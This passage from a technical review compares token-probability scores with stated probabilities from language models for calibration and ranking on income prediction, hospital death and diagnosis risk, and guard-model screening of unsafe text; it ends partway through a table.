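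Ren and colleagues did not report the calibration of stated scores, so their work supports only the finding that token scores are often miscalibrated. All the models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the advantage of stated scores on Census data may differ in newer ones.

Income also differs from harm in how common the positive outcome is. The real rate on the income task is 0.37, so if a model's scores are all 0.20 too high, they average 0.57 and overstate the rate by about half. If one action in 100 does harm, the same error gives an average score of 0.21, which is 21 times the real rate.

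## Predicting death and illness in hospital patients

Hospitals use risk scores to decide which patients need closer watching or a bed in intensive care. Their records usually show how each patient fared, so these records test a risk score more directly than exam questions do. Death is also much rarer than a high income. In the hospital datasets used to test language models, between 3% and 20% of patients died.

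### Sepsis, arrhythmia and heart failure

Before ordering a test, a doctor estimates how likely the patient is to have the disease, called the pre-test probability. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could supply this estimate for 660 patients at a large US medical centre. Physicians had reviewed the patients' charts and found sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) in 43%, arrhythmia (an irregular heartbeat) in 16% and congestive heart failure in 11%. Although these labels are annotations, they concern which conditions the patients actually had.

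The researchers wrote each patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results into a sentence and gave it to Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Chat. For the token score, they asked whether the patient had the disease, offered "A. Yes" and "B. No", and renormalized the probabilities of the two options. For the stated score, they asked how likely the disease was and took the percentage in the reply. They also trained XGBoost on the activations from the language model's last layer, using the physicians' labels. For comparison, they trained a conventional XGBoost model on the original measurements.

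The average AUROC was 0.499 for the token scores and 0.509 for the stated scores, so neither ranked patients better than guessing. XGBoost models trained on the activations did much better. For sepsis, XGBoost reached an AUROC of 0.71 with Mistral's activations, close to the conventional model, which was the best method for all three diagnoses. The activations therefore still held useful information from the laboratory results. However, XGBoost could learn from the labels which results were dangerous, so this doesn't show that the language model had encoded that.

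The table gives the calibration errors when the description left out sex, race and ethnicity.

| Method | Sepsis | Arrhythmia | Heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, token score | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Mistral, stated score | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Llama, token score | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Llama, stated score | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Conventional XGBoost | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The token scores all lay between 0.323 and 0.337, even though they look better calibrated than the stated ones. A constant score of 0.33 would have errors of 0.10, 0.17 and 0.22 on the three diagnoses, roughly as in the table. The error is small for sepsis only because its real rate happens to be near the score of about 0.33 that the models gave every patient.

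The stated scores were very sensitive to small changes in the description. When the researchers added the patient's sex, Llama's error for heart failure fell from 0.77 to 0.01. Since 11% of the patients had heart failure, an error of 0.77 means that the stated risk averaged about 0.88, if it was too high throughout. Adding the patient's sex apparently brought that average down to about 0.11. The published template also describes every patient as "getting worse", which may have raised the stated risks.

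### Token scores on medical questions

Gu, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Medical Predictions of Large Language Models*, found a clear advantage for token scores, but none of their labels records a patient's outcome. Four of their five datasets consist of exam questions: two medical subjects from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice tests, and the medical licensing exams of the United States and mainland China. The fifth comes from the notes of 200 patients in the Mass General Brigham hospital system, and its labels are social facts that annotators found in them, such as whether the patient was married, had a job or smoked.

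The researchers reduced every question to the correct option and one wrong option. Each model had to give its choice, the probability that the choice was correct, and an explanation. The token score was the probability of the chosen letter. The table gives the AUROC for two of the datasets, with the token score first and the stated score second.

| Model | US licensing exam | Patient notes |
|---|---|---|
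| Gemma 2 27B | 0.902 / 0.854 | 0.982 / 0.974 |
| Mistral Large | 0.941 / 0.918 | 0.984 / 0.971 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.854 / 0.806 | 0.975 / 0.928 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.922 / 0.861 | 0.979 / 0.944 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.895 / 0.905 | 0.970 / 0.959 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.963 / 0.932 | 0.966 / 0.951 |

Across all five datasets, the token score had the higher AUROC in 29 of 30 comparisons, by an average of 0.035. The exception was Qwen2 72B on the US exam. The paper's text identifies Llama 3.1 70B as the exception, but its table shows the token score ahead for that model. As with the Census records, ties probably explain part of the gap, because the models mostly stated round numbers such as 80% or 90%. Some models also stated a probability below 50% for the option they had chosen, which contradicts the choice.

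The gap was generally larger in smaller versions of the same models. Both scores ranked answers less well in the smaller versions, but the ranking by stated scores worsened more.

The gap also grew when one label was rare. Gu and colleagues measured this with the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which summarizes precision, the share of flagged cases that are really positive, over all possible thresholds. Guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of positive cases, so a high AUPRC is harder to reach when positives are rare. The researchers treated "option A is correct" as the positive label and swapped the options until A was correct in only 5% of the questions. This changed how often A was correct but not the medical content of the questions, so the experiment can't show how well either score handles a rare illness, where the model also has to account for how seldom the illness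 occurs.

### Reasoning before the answer

Developers would like a model to explain its reasoning before it answers, because a one-word answer gives a doctor nothing to check. *TRIAGE* (Jang, Chu et al., 2026) examined how explaining first changes the token score. The study used the records of 3,228 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III, a public research database. Two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-14B, predicted from the first 48 hours whether each patient would die in hospital. About 13% of the patients in the full dataset died.

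When the models answered "Yes" or "No" immediately, their confidence in the predicted label ranged from 0.5 to 1, but when they reasoned first, it clustered near 1. For gpt-oss-120b, the lowest confidence for any patient was 0.9998. A token score this extreme is little more than a yes-or-no prediction of death or survival, so it barely helps to identify which of two high-risk patients is in more danger.

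Jang and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the reasoning often ends by stating the result, such as that the patient is likely to die, and the model then only has to repeat it. gpt-oss-120b classified 71.7% of its own rationales and 44.1% of Qwen3-14B's as ending this way. But gpt-oss-120b's confidence was at least 0.9998 for every patient, including the 28.3% whose rationales did not end with a result, so this can't be the whole cause. Presumably, a rationale can determine the answer without stating it.

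The other explanation is that the reasoning tends to be one-sided. In an example from a similar dataset, gpt-oss-120b wrote several rationales for the same patient. One cited only signs of deterioration and predicted death, while another cited only signs of recovery and predicted survival. This shows where the uncertainty went. The probability of each answer, given only the patient's record, is an average over all the rationales that the model might write:

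P(death | record) = sum over rationales r of P(r | record) × P(death | record, r).

If 30% of the possible rationales lead to "death" with a probability of 0.9999 and the rest lead to "survival" with the same probability, the average probability of "death" is 0.30. However, a token score read after one rationale is either 0.9999 or 0.0001, because the model's uncertainty is now in which rationale it writes.

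To address this, the researchers added one instruction: "Weigh the evidence for survival and for in-hospital death, then decide." They then sampled ten replies per patient and used the share that predicted death as the risk score, which estimates the average above.

| Model and prompt | AUROC | AUPRC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, standard | 0.760 | 0.288 | 0.236 | 0.211 |
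| gpt-oss-120b, two-sided | 0.755 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.185 |
| Qwen3-14B, standard | 0.693 | 0.190 | 0.583 | 0.519 |
| Qwen3-14B, two-sided | 0.708 | 0.201 | 0.575 | 0.507 |

The instruction to consider both sides helped only a little. Assigning every patient a risk of 0.13 would give a Brier score of about 0.11, far better than the score in any of the four rows. Qwen3-14B's calibration error of 0.583 implies that it predicted death in roughly 70% of its replies, and the instruction barely changed that.

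### Sampled answers against a stated number

A developer who wants a graded score from a reasoning model can sample many yes-or-no answers and use the share that are yes, or ask once for a number. Jang and colleagues compared the two methods with gpt-oss-120b on the same patients. The share of yes answers had a higher AUPRC than the stated number only when they sampled about 30 or more replies per patient, which takes roughly 30 times the compute.

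Sampling takes many replies partly because the share predicting death varies randomly from one sample to another. Suppose the model would predict death in 20% of its replies for one patient and 40% for another. With ten replies each, the second patient's share is no higher than the first's about 22% of the time. With 30 replies each, this happens only about 6% of the time. Asking the model to state a probability avoids this variation if it can summarize its uncertainty within one reply.

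For this reason, the researchers used stated scores for every model they had not trained themselves. They gave two reasons for using token scores for the model they did train. The first is that token scores distinguish more patients. Without reasoning, gpt-oss-120b produced 1,375 different token scores but only 55 different stated ones. The second is that token scores are easier to train. A hospital record shows whether a patient died but not what the risk was, so it doesn't contain the number the model should state. If the developer used 1 and 0 as the target numbers, the model would learn to state only extremes. Token scores avoid this problem because log loss on the answer token needs only the label "died" or "survived". However, ConfTuner's tokenized Brier score trains stated numbers from the same kind of label, which makes this advantage smaller.

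### A token score trained on outcomes

The TRIAGE method keeps the written reasoning but splits it into two rationales, one with the evidence for survival and one with the evidence for death. The model then writes a heading and a single token, "0" or "1", without summarizing the rationales first. The token score comes from the probabilities of those two tokens.

Jang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model, in two stages. In the supervised stage, it learned from example rationales written by a stronger model, which had to assume one outcome at a time and list only the evidence that supported it. In the reinforcement learning stage, a rationale received a higher reward if it gave a patient who died higher log-odds of death than the survivors in the same batch, or gave a survivor lower log-odds than those who died. They also kept training with log loss on the final token throughout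 this stage. The table gives results for MIMIC-III.

| Model | Score | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | Stated | 0.693 | 0.609 | 0.484 |
| gpt-oss-120b, untrained | Stated | 0.766 | 0.244 | 0.174 |
| TRIAGE, supervised stage | Token | 0.864 | 0.214 | 0.153 |
| TRIAGE, both stages | Token | 0.867 | 0.032 | 0.077 |

The final model also ranked these patients slightly better than the best specialized medical model, which had an AUROC of 0.855. But the models in the table differ in training as well as in the kind of score, so the table can't show that token scores are better than stated ones.

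In a further experiment, most of the improvement in ranking appeared to come from training on outcomes. On P12, another set of intensive-care patients, supervised training raised the AUROC from 0.697 to 0.864 when the model gave only an answer. Adding rationales for both outcomes gave doctors an explanation without worsening the ranking (0.869), but with one-sided rationales the AUROC fell to 0.838, even after averaging ten replies.

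Calibration improved mainly in the reinforcement learning stage. Across five datasets, four on deaths and one on sepsis, the average calibration error fell from 0.180 after supervised training to 0.038 after reinforcement learning. One likely cause of the higher error after supervised training is that the researchers gave extra weight to patients who died or developed sepsis, because there were so few. A model trained on a higher proportion of deaths than occurs in the hospital will learn to give risk scores that are too high.

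### Risks that are too high for everyone

Models not trained on local outcomes often overestimate the risk of death, whichever score they use. In *MedJev*, a model's token scores for death in hospital, read without any reasoning, averaged 0.312, but only 2.6% of the patients died. The model still ranked patients by risk very well, with an AUROC of 0.926, compared with 0.902 for XGBoost trained on up to 1,000 labelled patients.

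MedJev was trained on clinical notes from the same hospital database as the test patients, which may have helped it. But Qwen3.5-9B, the general model it descends from, also reached 0.899, with an even larger calibration error of 0.43. Like the models that Ren and colleagues tested, both gave higher scores to likelier cases, but their scores did not match how common the outcome was.

Platt scaling on local records reduced MedJev's calibration error from 0.286 to 0.007 and left the ranking of patients unchanged. With only 50 labelled patients, the error was about 0.03, which is close to the 0.026 error from giving everyone a score of zero when 2.6% of patients die. Fifty patients would include only one or two deaths, which is enough to show that the scores are far too high but hardly enough to estimate the risk of death at each score.

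Stated scores can be too high in the same way. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5.3 Instant the records of 435 intensive-care patients with a brain haemorrhage, 86 of whom died, and had it write a probability of death for each patient. The AUROC was between 0.861 and 0.874, depending on the prompt, compared with 0.913 for XGBoost trained on 1,016 other patients. All 435 patients were in a single prompt, so the model could compare them with one another, which most monitoring systems would not allow.

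Kuo and colleagues did no calibration analysis and warn against treating their results as direct evidence of miscalibration, but their figures show that the scores were too high. With the plainest prompt, about 237 patients scored at least 0.5, and 83 of them (35%) died. The average score in this group was therefore at least 0.15 too high. When the prompt included example patients, all of whom had died, about 301 patients scored at least 0.5, and 28% of them died. The best threshold for balancing missed deaths against false alarms was between 0.74 and 0.88 for the language model and 0.16 for XGBoost.

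Stated scores are not always this far off. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* tested a language model's stated probabilities that patients would lose blood supply to part of the brain in the days after a bleed. It measured calibration by fitting

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the score,

where perfect calibration means a = 0 and b = 1. A value of b below 1 means that the scores are too extreme. Over three phases of care, b was 0.81, 0.90 and 0.97, which is close to ideal. In the last phase, a was −0.35, so a stated risk of 0.40 corresponded to a real one of about 0.32. The Brier scores were between 0.183 and 0.189. About 30% of the patients had the complication, so a constant score would have achieved 0.21. The model's numbers were thus fairly honest, but they did not separate the patients very well.

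### Showing the model other patients

A developer can put example patients with known outcomes into the prompt instead of correcting the scores afterwards. Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, tested this with stated scores from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old. One task was to predict whether an emergency department patient would move to intensive care within 24 hours. Without examples, GPT-4 had an AUROC of 0.602 and a Brier score of 0.219. With five similar patients in the prompt, the AUROC barely changed, to 0.610, but the Brier score improved to 0.152. The examples seem to have improved GPT-4's estimate of how common the outcome was more than its ability to distinguish the patients who would have it.

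The Brier score can be misleading on its own when the outcome is rare. Without examples, GPT-3.5 had an AUROC of 0.517, close to guessing, but its Brier score of 0.060 was much better than GPT-4's. A model can achieve this by assigning nearly every patient a low risk. A conventional model based on decision trees did better on both measures, with an AUROC of 0.894 and a Brier score of 0.042.

*Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) reports a similar result for token scores. The study asked Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, whether a patient would survive the next 90 days. It computed the risk as the renormalized probability of the label for death, and warns that renormalizing does not make this a calibrated risk.

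Labelled examples in a prompt are more useful when there are too few patients to train a conventional model well. In *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, Bigan and Dufour (2026) gave GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B prompts with 10, 20 or 50 labelled patients and asked them to predict death within 30 days of admission for sepsis, the spread of stomach cancer to the lymph nodes, or the type of a leukaemia. The token score for the outcome the model chose was the probability of its whole answer, such as "dies", and the score for the other outcome was 1 minus that probability.

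With 10 labelled patients as examples, both language models ranked new patients by risk better than every conventional method on all three tasks. The advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the names of the measurements with codes and rescaled the values. These changes preserved the statistical patterns in the examples, so the advantage came from the models' prior medical knowledge.

The token scores were very poorly calibrated, and most were near 0 or 1. After the researchers corrected them with a flexible curve fitted to the labelled patients, the Brier score was similar to that of the best conventional models. Platt scaling, which had worked well for MedJev, was less useful here. It squeezed the scores into a narrow range, which can lower the average error but also remove differences between patients that a doctor needs. On two of the three tasks, decisions based on the rescaled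 scores were worse than decisions based on the raw ones.

### Why the Census results can also hold

On the Census records, stated scores were usually better calibrated, and token scores usually ranked people slightly better. Gu and colleagues measured only ranking, so their result agrees with the Census experiments. The result from Bentegeac and colleagues on medical exam questions also agrees with them.

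Wagner and Abend (2025) give a theoretical reason to expect this split in *Express Your Doubts*. They argue that a model trained to respond to users predicts a response, and the probability of a response need not match the probability of an event. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and a user asks which side will come up. The best answer is always "heads", so a well-trained model might give that token a probability near 1. If the user asks for the probability of heads, the best answer is "70%". Wagner and Abend therefore favour stated probabilities. But their argument is about what the numbers mean, and a model can still state the wrong probability, as GPT-5.3 Instant did for many haemorrhage patients.

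The results of Gao and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the Census results, because in their study the stated scores were usually worse calibrated than the token scores. But tuned models in the Census experiments had pushed the token scores for income towards 0 and 1, whereas the token scores for diagnoses in Gao and colleagues' study hardly varied and were close to the real rates partly by luck.

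Model size explains part of the variation. Verbalized scores from small models tend to be less informative, and in *MedJev* a 2-billion-parameter model also ranked deaths much worse with token scores than its 9-billion-parameter relative (0.711 against 0.899). But size can't explain why Llama-3-70B did no better than chance on the three diagnoses, since a model of the same family and size ranked incomes with an AUROC of about 0.85. The evidence in the prompt is a more likely reason. A job title and years of schooling are plain-language clues to income, while a list of some two dozen laboratory values and vital signs needs expert interpretation. The task was also hard for conventional methods, which had an AUROC of about 0.71 for sepsis.

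Whether a model reasons before answering matters most when choosing between token scores and stated scores. The Census token scores came from models that answered without reasoning first. If they had reasoned, their token scores might have become nearly useless for ranking, as gpt-oss-120b's did, and could have lost their small advantage over stated scores. Stated scores were better calibrated on Census records, but this advantage remains untested for hospital deaths because no study has yet compared exact token scores with stated scores on the same patients' deaths, both with and without reasoning.

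## Flagging unsafe text when false alarms must be rare

Companies that run chatbots often screen text with guard models such as Llama Guard and Granite Guardian, which are language models trained to label a text "safe" or "unsafe". A guard model can check the user's prompt before the chatbot answers, or the chatbot's reply before the user sees it. The company uses the token score for "unsafe" as the risk score and blocks any text that scores above a threshold it chooses.

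The threshold has to be strict because most text is harmless. Suppose a service handles a million messages a day and 1% of them are harmful. A guard that flags 10% of the harmless messages raises 99,000 false alarms a day, about ten for every harmful message. Even a 1% false-positive rate produces 9,900 false alarms a day, so recall at that rate is a more useful test here than accuracy.

No dataset in this research records harm that a text caused, so every result below measures how well a score predicts an annotated label.

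### How well guard models are calibrated

Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on twelve public datasets. WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error on prompts, at 0.144. MD-Judge, which judges only replies, had the lowest on replies, at 0.114. Several models gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 0.9. Calibration error also varied widely between datasets. WildGuard's was 0.044 on one set of prompts and 0.338 on another.

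The researchers also tried jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety training. WildGuard classified these prompts well, with an F1 score of 0.928, but its calibration error was 0.349. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

These two figures don't fit the paper's general finding of overconfidence. An F1 of 0.928 means that at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong. Confidence can't exceed 1, so overconfidence can't add more to the calibration error than the share of wrong verdicts, which is at most 0.134. If both figures cover the same prompts, most of the calibration error must come from verdicts whose confidence was too low.

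Calibration on replies to jailbreaks depended on which chatbot wrote the replies. Llama Guard's calibration error was 0.105 on replies from Llama 2 and 0.494 on replies from Solar. Liu and colleagues suggest that guards trained on one chatbot's replies don't generalize well to replies from others. Meta trained Llama Guard on replies from its own Llama models.

A guard's score for a reply can also depend too much on the prompt. The researchers took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts and replaced every reply with a blank space, which is harmless. Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 0.63 after the safe prompts but only 0.16 after the unsafe ones.

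Correcting the scores without suitable labelled examples was difficult. Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature on one small dataset and applied it to the others, which lowered the average error for prompts by at most 0.022. They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labelled examples. They gave the guard a blank text, treated any preference between the output labels as bias, and divided each label's probability for the real text by its probability for the blank one.

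Contextual calibration lowered the average error for prompts in five of six guards but raised WildGuard's from 0.144 to 0.241. WildGuard correctly gave a blank prompt a 0.995 probability of being safe, but the method treated this as a bias to remove. It divides the "safe" and "unsafe" probabilities by 0.995 and 0.005, which multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199, so a risk score of 0.01 becomes 0.67.

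### Newer guard models

Newer guards are not consistently better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen models on seven datasets. One, PHTest, contains harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. Log loss penalizes confident errors most heavily and is lower for better scores.

| Guard model | ECE | Log loss | Accuracy on PHTest |
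|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.095 | 0.47 | 94.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.127 | 1.69 | 93.2% |
| WildGuard | 0.109 | 0.48 | 77.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.138 | 0.48 | 80.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 0.118 | 0.35 | 73.3% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0.088 | 0.33 | 87.9% |

Llama Guard 4 had a higher calibration error than its predecessor and a far higher log loss. Its log loss was worse than the 0.69 that would result from giving every text an uninformative score of 0.5. Some of its wrong verdicts must have had a confidence very close to 1. Qwen3Guard 8B ranked texts best on average over the other six datasets, but its calibration error was among the higher ones.

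These errors are lower than those Liu and colleagues found, even on the same datasets. For Llama Guard 3 on XSTest, a set of prompts that tests for needless refusals, Liu and colleagues found an error of 0.139, while the later paper reports 0.077. Details such as the prompt template may explain the difference, so a figure from one paper is a poor predictor of what another developer will measure.

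The researchers' own model, LLaDA-Guard, computes its score differently. An ordinary guard reads the text and predicts the label. LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words, tells the model that the text is unsafe, and measures how much probability the model gives to the hidden words. It then does the same with the label "safe". The score is

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^−s), where s = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe).

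By Bayes' rule, this is the probability that the text is unsafe if safe and unsafe texts are equally likely beforehand. Every hidden word contributes to the score, so one alarming phrase should have less influence. In tests that revealed prompts a tenth at a time, the scores of ordinary guards often jumped from near 0 to near 1 at a single phrase, while LLaDA-Guard's rose more gradually.

LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average calibration error, though only slightly lower than Llama Guard 3's. It is unclear how much the new score contributed to this, because Lek and colleagues give no calibration error for the ordinary label probability they also read from the same trained model. That probability classified and ranked texts less well than the new score.

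A test with 250 safe replies, each attached once to a safe prompt and once to an unsafe one, confirmed that the prompt influences whether a reply is flagged. With the unsafe prompt, the share of replies flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. It didn't rise for Google's ShieldGemma, which uses a separate template for judging replies.

### Both scores on the same texts

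None of these experiments included stated scores. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared stated scores with token scores on about 1,400 texts from seven datasets, using six general-purpose models. Each model decided whether to flag each text and stated its confidence from 1 to 10. The token score was the probability of the chosen option.

Hu measured ranking, or how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones, by the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). AURC is the error rate among the most confident verdicts, averaged over every possible share of verdicts kept, so lower is better. The last column gives the token score's calibration error on half of the texts, after Hu fitted one temperature per model on the other half.

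| Model | ECE, token / stated | AURC, token / stated | ECE, token with temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.126 / 0.088 | 0.048 / 0.067 | 0.038 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 / 0.105 | 0.082 / 0.097 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.195 / 0.086 | 0.096 / 0.102 | 0.051 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.197 / 0.166 | 0.137 / 0.152 | 0.035 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 / 0.040 | 0.246 / 0.305 | 0.048 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 / 0.189 | 0.300 / 0.329 | 0.118 |

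In all six models, the stated score was better calibrated but the token score ranked verdicts better, as on the Census income task. Fitting a temperature also gave the token score the lower calibration error in every model except OLMo. A developer with several hundred labelled texts therefore has little reason to prefer the stated score, although Hu didn't correct the stated scores in the same way. The temperature helped much more here than in Liu and colleagues' experiments, probably because Hu fitted it on texts from the same datasets.

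A model with low calibration error could still be a poor filter. OLMo had almost the lowest calibration error for token scores but missed 54% of the harmful texts. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless texts. Its calibration error stayed above 0.1 after temperature scaling, which can't correct scores that are biased towards one label.

Hu also ran four guard models on six of the datasets. They had lower calibration errors and fewer false alarms than the general models, whose false-alarm rate averaged 33%. But even ShieldGemma, which flagged the least text, flagged 3.8% of the harmless texts at its normal threshold and missed half of the harmful ones. Keeping false alarms to 1% would require an even higher threshold.

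Half of the texts in this benchmark are harmful, so its calibrated scores would be too high in a service where harm is rarer. Suppose 90% of the benchmark texts that score 0.90 are harmful, which gives odds of 9 to 1. In a service where 1% of messages are harmful, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1. If harmful and harmless messages otherwise look like those in the benchmark, the odds of harm at this score fall to 9 to 99, a probability of 0.08. Recall at 1% false positives doesn't change, because recall is measured only on harmful texts and the false-positive rate only on harmless ones.

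### Hate speech without slurs

The same split appears less clearly in an older experiment. In *Don't Go To Extremes*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-3.5 whether statements were hateful. They removed statements with profanity from three datasets, so the models had to recognize hatred expressed indirectly. They compared token scores, stated percentages and the share of answers that agreed across different prompts.

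The token score had the highest AUROC in all nine combinations of model and dataset. AUROC here measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, not hateful statements from harmless ones. GPT-3.5's AUROC ranged from 0.667 to 0.959 with token scores and from 0.580 to 0.788 with stated scores. Mixtral's stated scores performed at about chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50 on every dataset.

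Each of the three methods had the lowest calibration error in three of the nine combinations. Zhang and colleagues explain this by the narrow range in which each method's scores fall, however difficult the dataset. The best-calibrated method was the one whose usual range lay closest to the model's accuracy. Mixtral's token scores lay mostly between 0.5 and 0.7, which happened to match its accuracy of 61% on the hardest dataset. Llama's agreement scores lay mostly above 0.9, which matched its accuracy of 92% on the easiest.

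The stated scores may have come partly from the prompt, which contained six solved examples with confidences of 60%, 70% or 90%. Those confidences average 73%, and the stated scores clustered between 0.7 and 0.8. Accuracy on the hard dataset was close to this range, so copying the examples would have produced good calibration without any judgment by the model.

### Recall at 1% false positives

A score that ranks texts well on average can still fail at the strict threshold that a filter needs. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested both scores at this threshold, with and without written reasoning. The main comparison used QwQ-32B, an open model trained to reason before it answers. The researchers turned the reasoning off by inserting an empty reasoning section at the start of the reply.

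Both scores came from one prompt for a label, "Safe" or "Unsafe", and a confidence from 0 to 100. The table gives the share of harmful texts caught at a 1% false positive rate for six of the nine datasets and the weighted average of all nine.

| Dataset | Token, no reasoning | Token, reasoning | Stated, no reasoning | Stated, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation (prompts) | 23.2% | 6.7% | 5.2% | 29.0% |
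| ToxicChat (prompts) | 46.8% | 25.8% | 25.8% | 28.3% |
| WildGuard (prompts) | 54.1% | 33.4% | 35.4% | 36.6% |
| Aegis (prompts) | 39.7% | 31.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| BeaverTails (replies) | 20.0% | 7.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| XSTest (replies) | 94.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 42.3% |
| All nine | 30.6% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Without reasoning, the token score caught more harmful texts than the stated score on every dataset. Reasoning cut the token score's average recall almost in half and raised the stated score's, leaving the two nearly equal. With reasoning, the stated score was ahead on three of the four sets of prompts (OpenAI Moderation, ToxicChat and WildGuard). It beat the other three methods on OpenAI Moderation, but the token score without reasoning was still well ahead on ToxicChat and WildGuard.

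The stated score did worst on chatbot replies. Without reasoning, its recall was zero on all five sets of replies, while the token score caught between 7% and 95% of the harmful ones. With reasoning, the stated score's recall was still zero on three of the five sets.

The prompt may have made the stated scores worse. One of its sample answers pairs "Unsafe" with a confidence of 15, although confidence in the chosen label should be at least 50 when there are only two labels. This example could lead a model to give low scores to unsafe texts.

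### Why similar rankings give different recall

The two scores mostly agreed on which texts were riskier. Their Spearman correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical, averaged 0.859 without reasoning and 0.806 with it. On BeaverTails without reasoning, the correlation was 0.903, yet the token score flagged 20% of the harmful texts and the stated score flagged none.

Token scores and stated scores can correlate strongly across all texts yet differ widely in recall at 1% false positives, which depends only on the top of the ranking. Suppose there are 1,000 harmless and 500 harmful texts, and the 220 texts with the highest token scores include 20 harmless ones. A token-score threshold that allows 10 false alarms (1%) might catch 150 harmful texts, a recall of 30%. Now suppose the stated score is 100 for all 220 texts and ranks the rest in the same order as the token score. Flagging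 the texts that score 100 would raise 20 false alarms (2%), so the threshold has to exclude all 220 and recall is zero. The correlation between the two rankings is still 0.998.

Labelling errors also matter more at the top of the ranking. If 1% of the texts labelled harmless are actually harmful and a model gives them the highest scores, they use up the whole allowance of false alarms. The model's measured recall is then close to zero, even though it scored those texts correctly. Hu had two language models relabel 25 texts from each of six datasets. The models agreed well with the original labels overall, but on Aegis, which Chegini and colleagues also used, each disagreed on about four or five of the 25.

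### How reasoning makes the token score extreme

Chegini and colleagues measured how the token score changed as the model reasoned. They cut the reasoning off after each token, made the model give its label immediately, and recorded the probability of "Unsafe". For one harmless prompt, Llama-3-8B's probability rose from 9% to 99% by the end of its reasoning. The average probability across all the harmless texts that the model wrongly flagged also rose steadily towards 100%.

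That average includes only texts that ended up flagged, so it can't show that reasoning makes harmless texts look dangerous in general. The paper's other figures suggest the opposite. Without reasoning, Llama-3-8B wrongly flagged 1,095 harmless texts. Reasoning corrected 705 of these errors and added 63 new ones, reducing false alarms to 453. But the remaining false alarms tend to have scores as high as those of correct detections.

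When false alarms were limited to 1% of harmless texts, a Llama-3-8B model that the researchers fine-tuned as a guard caught 40.0% of harmful texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it. At the normal threshold, the model with reasoning caught 76.9% of harmful texts but also flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. Meeting the 1% limit required a stricter threshold, which removed more than nine in ten of these false alarms. If the scores had ordered the flagged texts randomly, this threshold would have removed correct detections at the same rate, leaving recall at 76.9% / 15.3, or about 5%. Actual recall was higher, so the scores still contained some information about which flagged texts were harmful.

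All eight models tested without fine-tuning also had lower recall at a 1% false-positive rate after reasoning. The researchers describe this as a trade-off for higher accuracy, but accuracy often rose only slightly. It rose by 0.2 percentage points for QwQ-32B and fell for Llama-3-8B and a version of DeepSeek-R1.

Reasoning seems to lower recall less when the prompt also asks for a confidence. With a prompt that asked only for the label, QwQ-32B's token score had a recall of 31.7% without reasoning and 8.1% with it. When the prompt also asked for a confidence, recall was 30.6% without reasoning and 16.8% with it. Perhaps asking for a number leads the model to address uncertainty about the label in its reasoning.

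In the TRIAGE experiments on hospital deaths, different rationales for one patient could lead to opposite predictions, so sampling several rationales recovered some of the uncertainty. This may work less well for guards. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports that when a guard that reasons about text and images wrote its reasoning again, only 2.5% of its verdicts on text changed. If nearly every sample gives the same verdict, the share of "unsafe" verdicts is almost as extreme as a single token score.

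### Averaging the two modes

Chegini and colleagues propose running the model once with reasoning and once without, then averaging the two token scores. If reasoning pushes every score to exactly 0 or 1, the average is above 0.5 for texts the model flagged after reasoning and below 0.5 for the rest. Within each group, the order depends on the score without reasoning. A harmless text then reaches the top only if the model flags it after reasoning and gives it a high score without reasoning.

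The remedy worked well for detecting hallucinations, where the model judged whether a given document supported an answer. On questions about Covid-19, QwQ-32B's recall at 1% false positives was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with it and 79.2% with the average. Reasoning helped on this dataset because the model wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the good answers at its normal threshold, which left few false alarms that could rank near the top.

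On unsafe text, averaging helped less. The table gives recall at 1% false positives over the nine safety datasets.

| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 21.7% | 3.5% | 20.0% |
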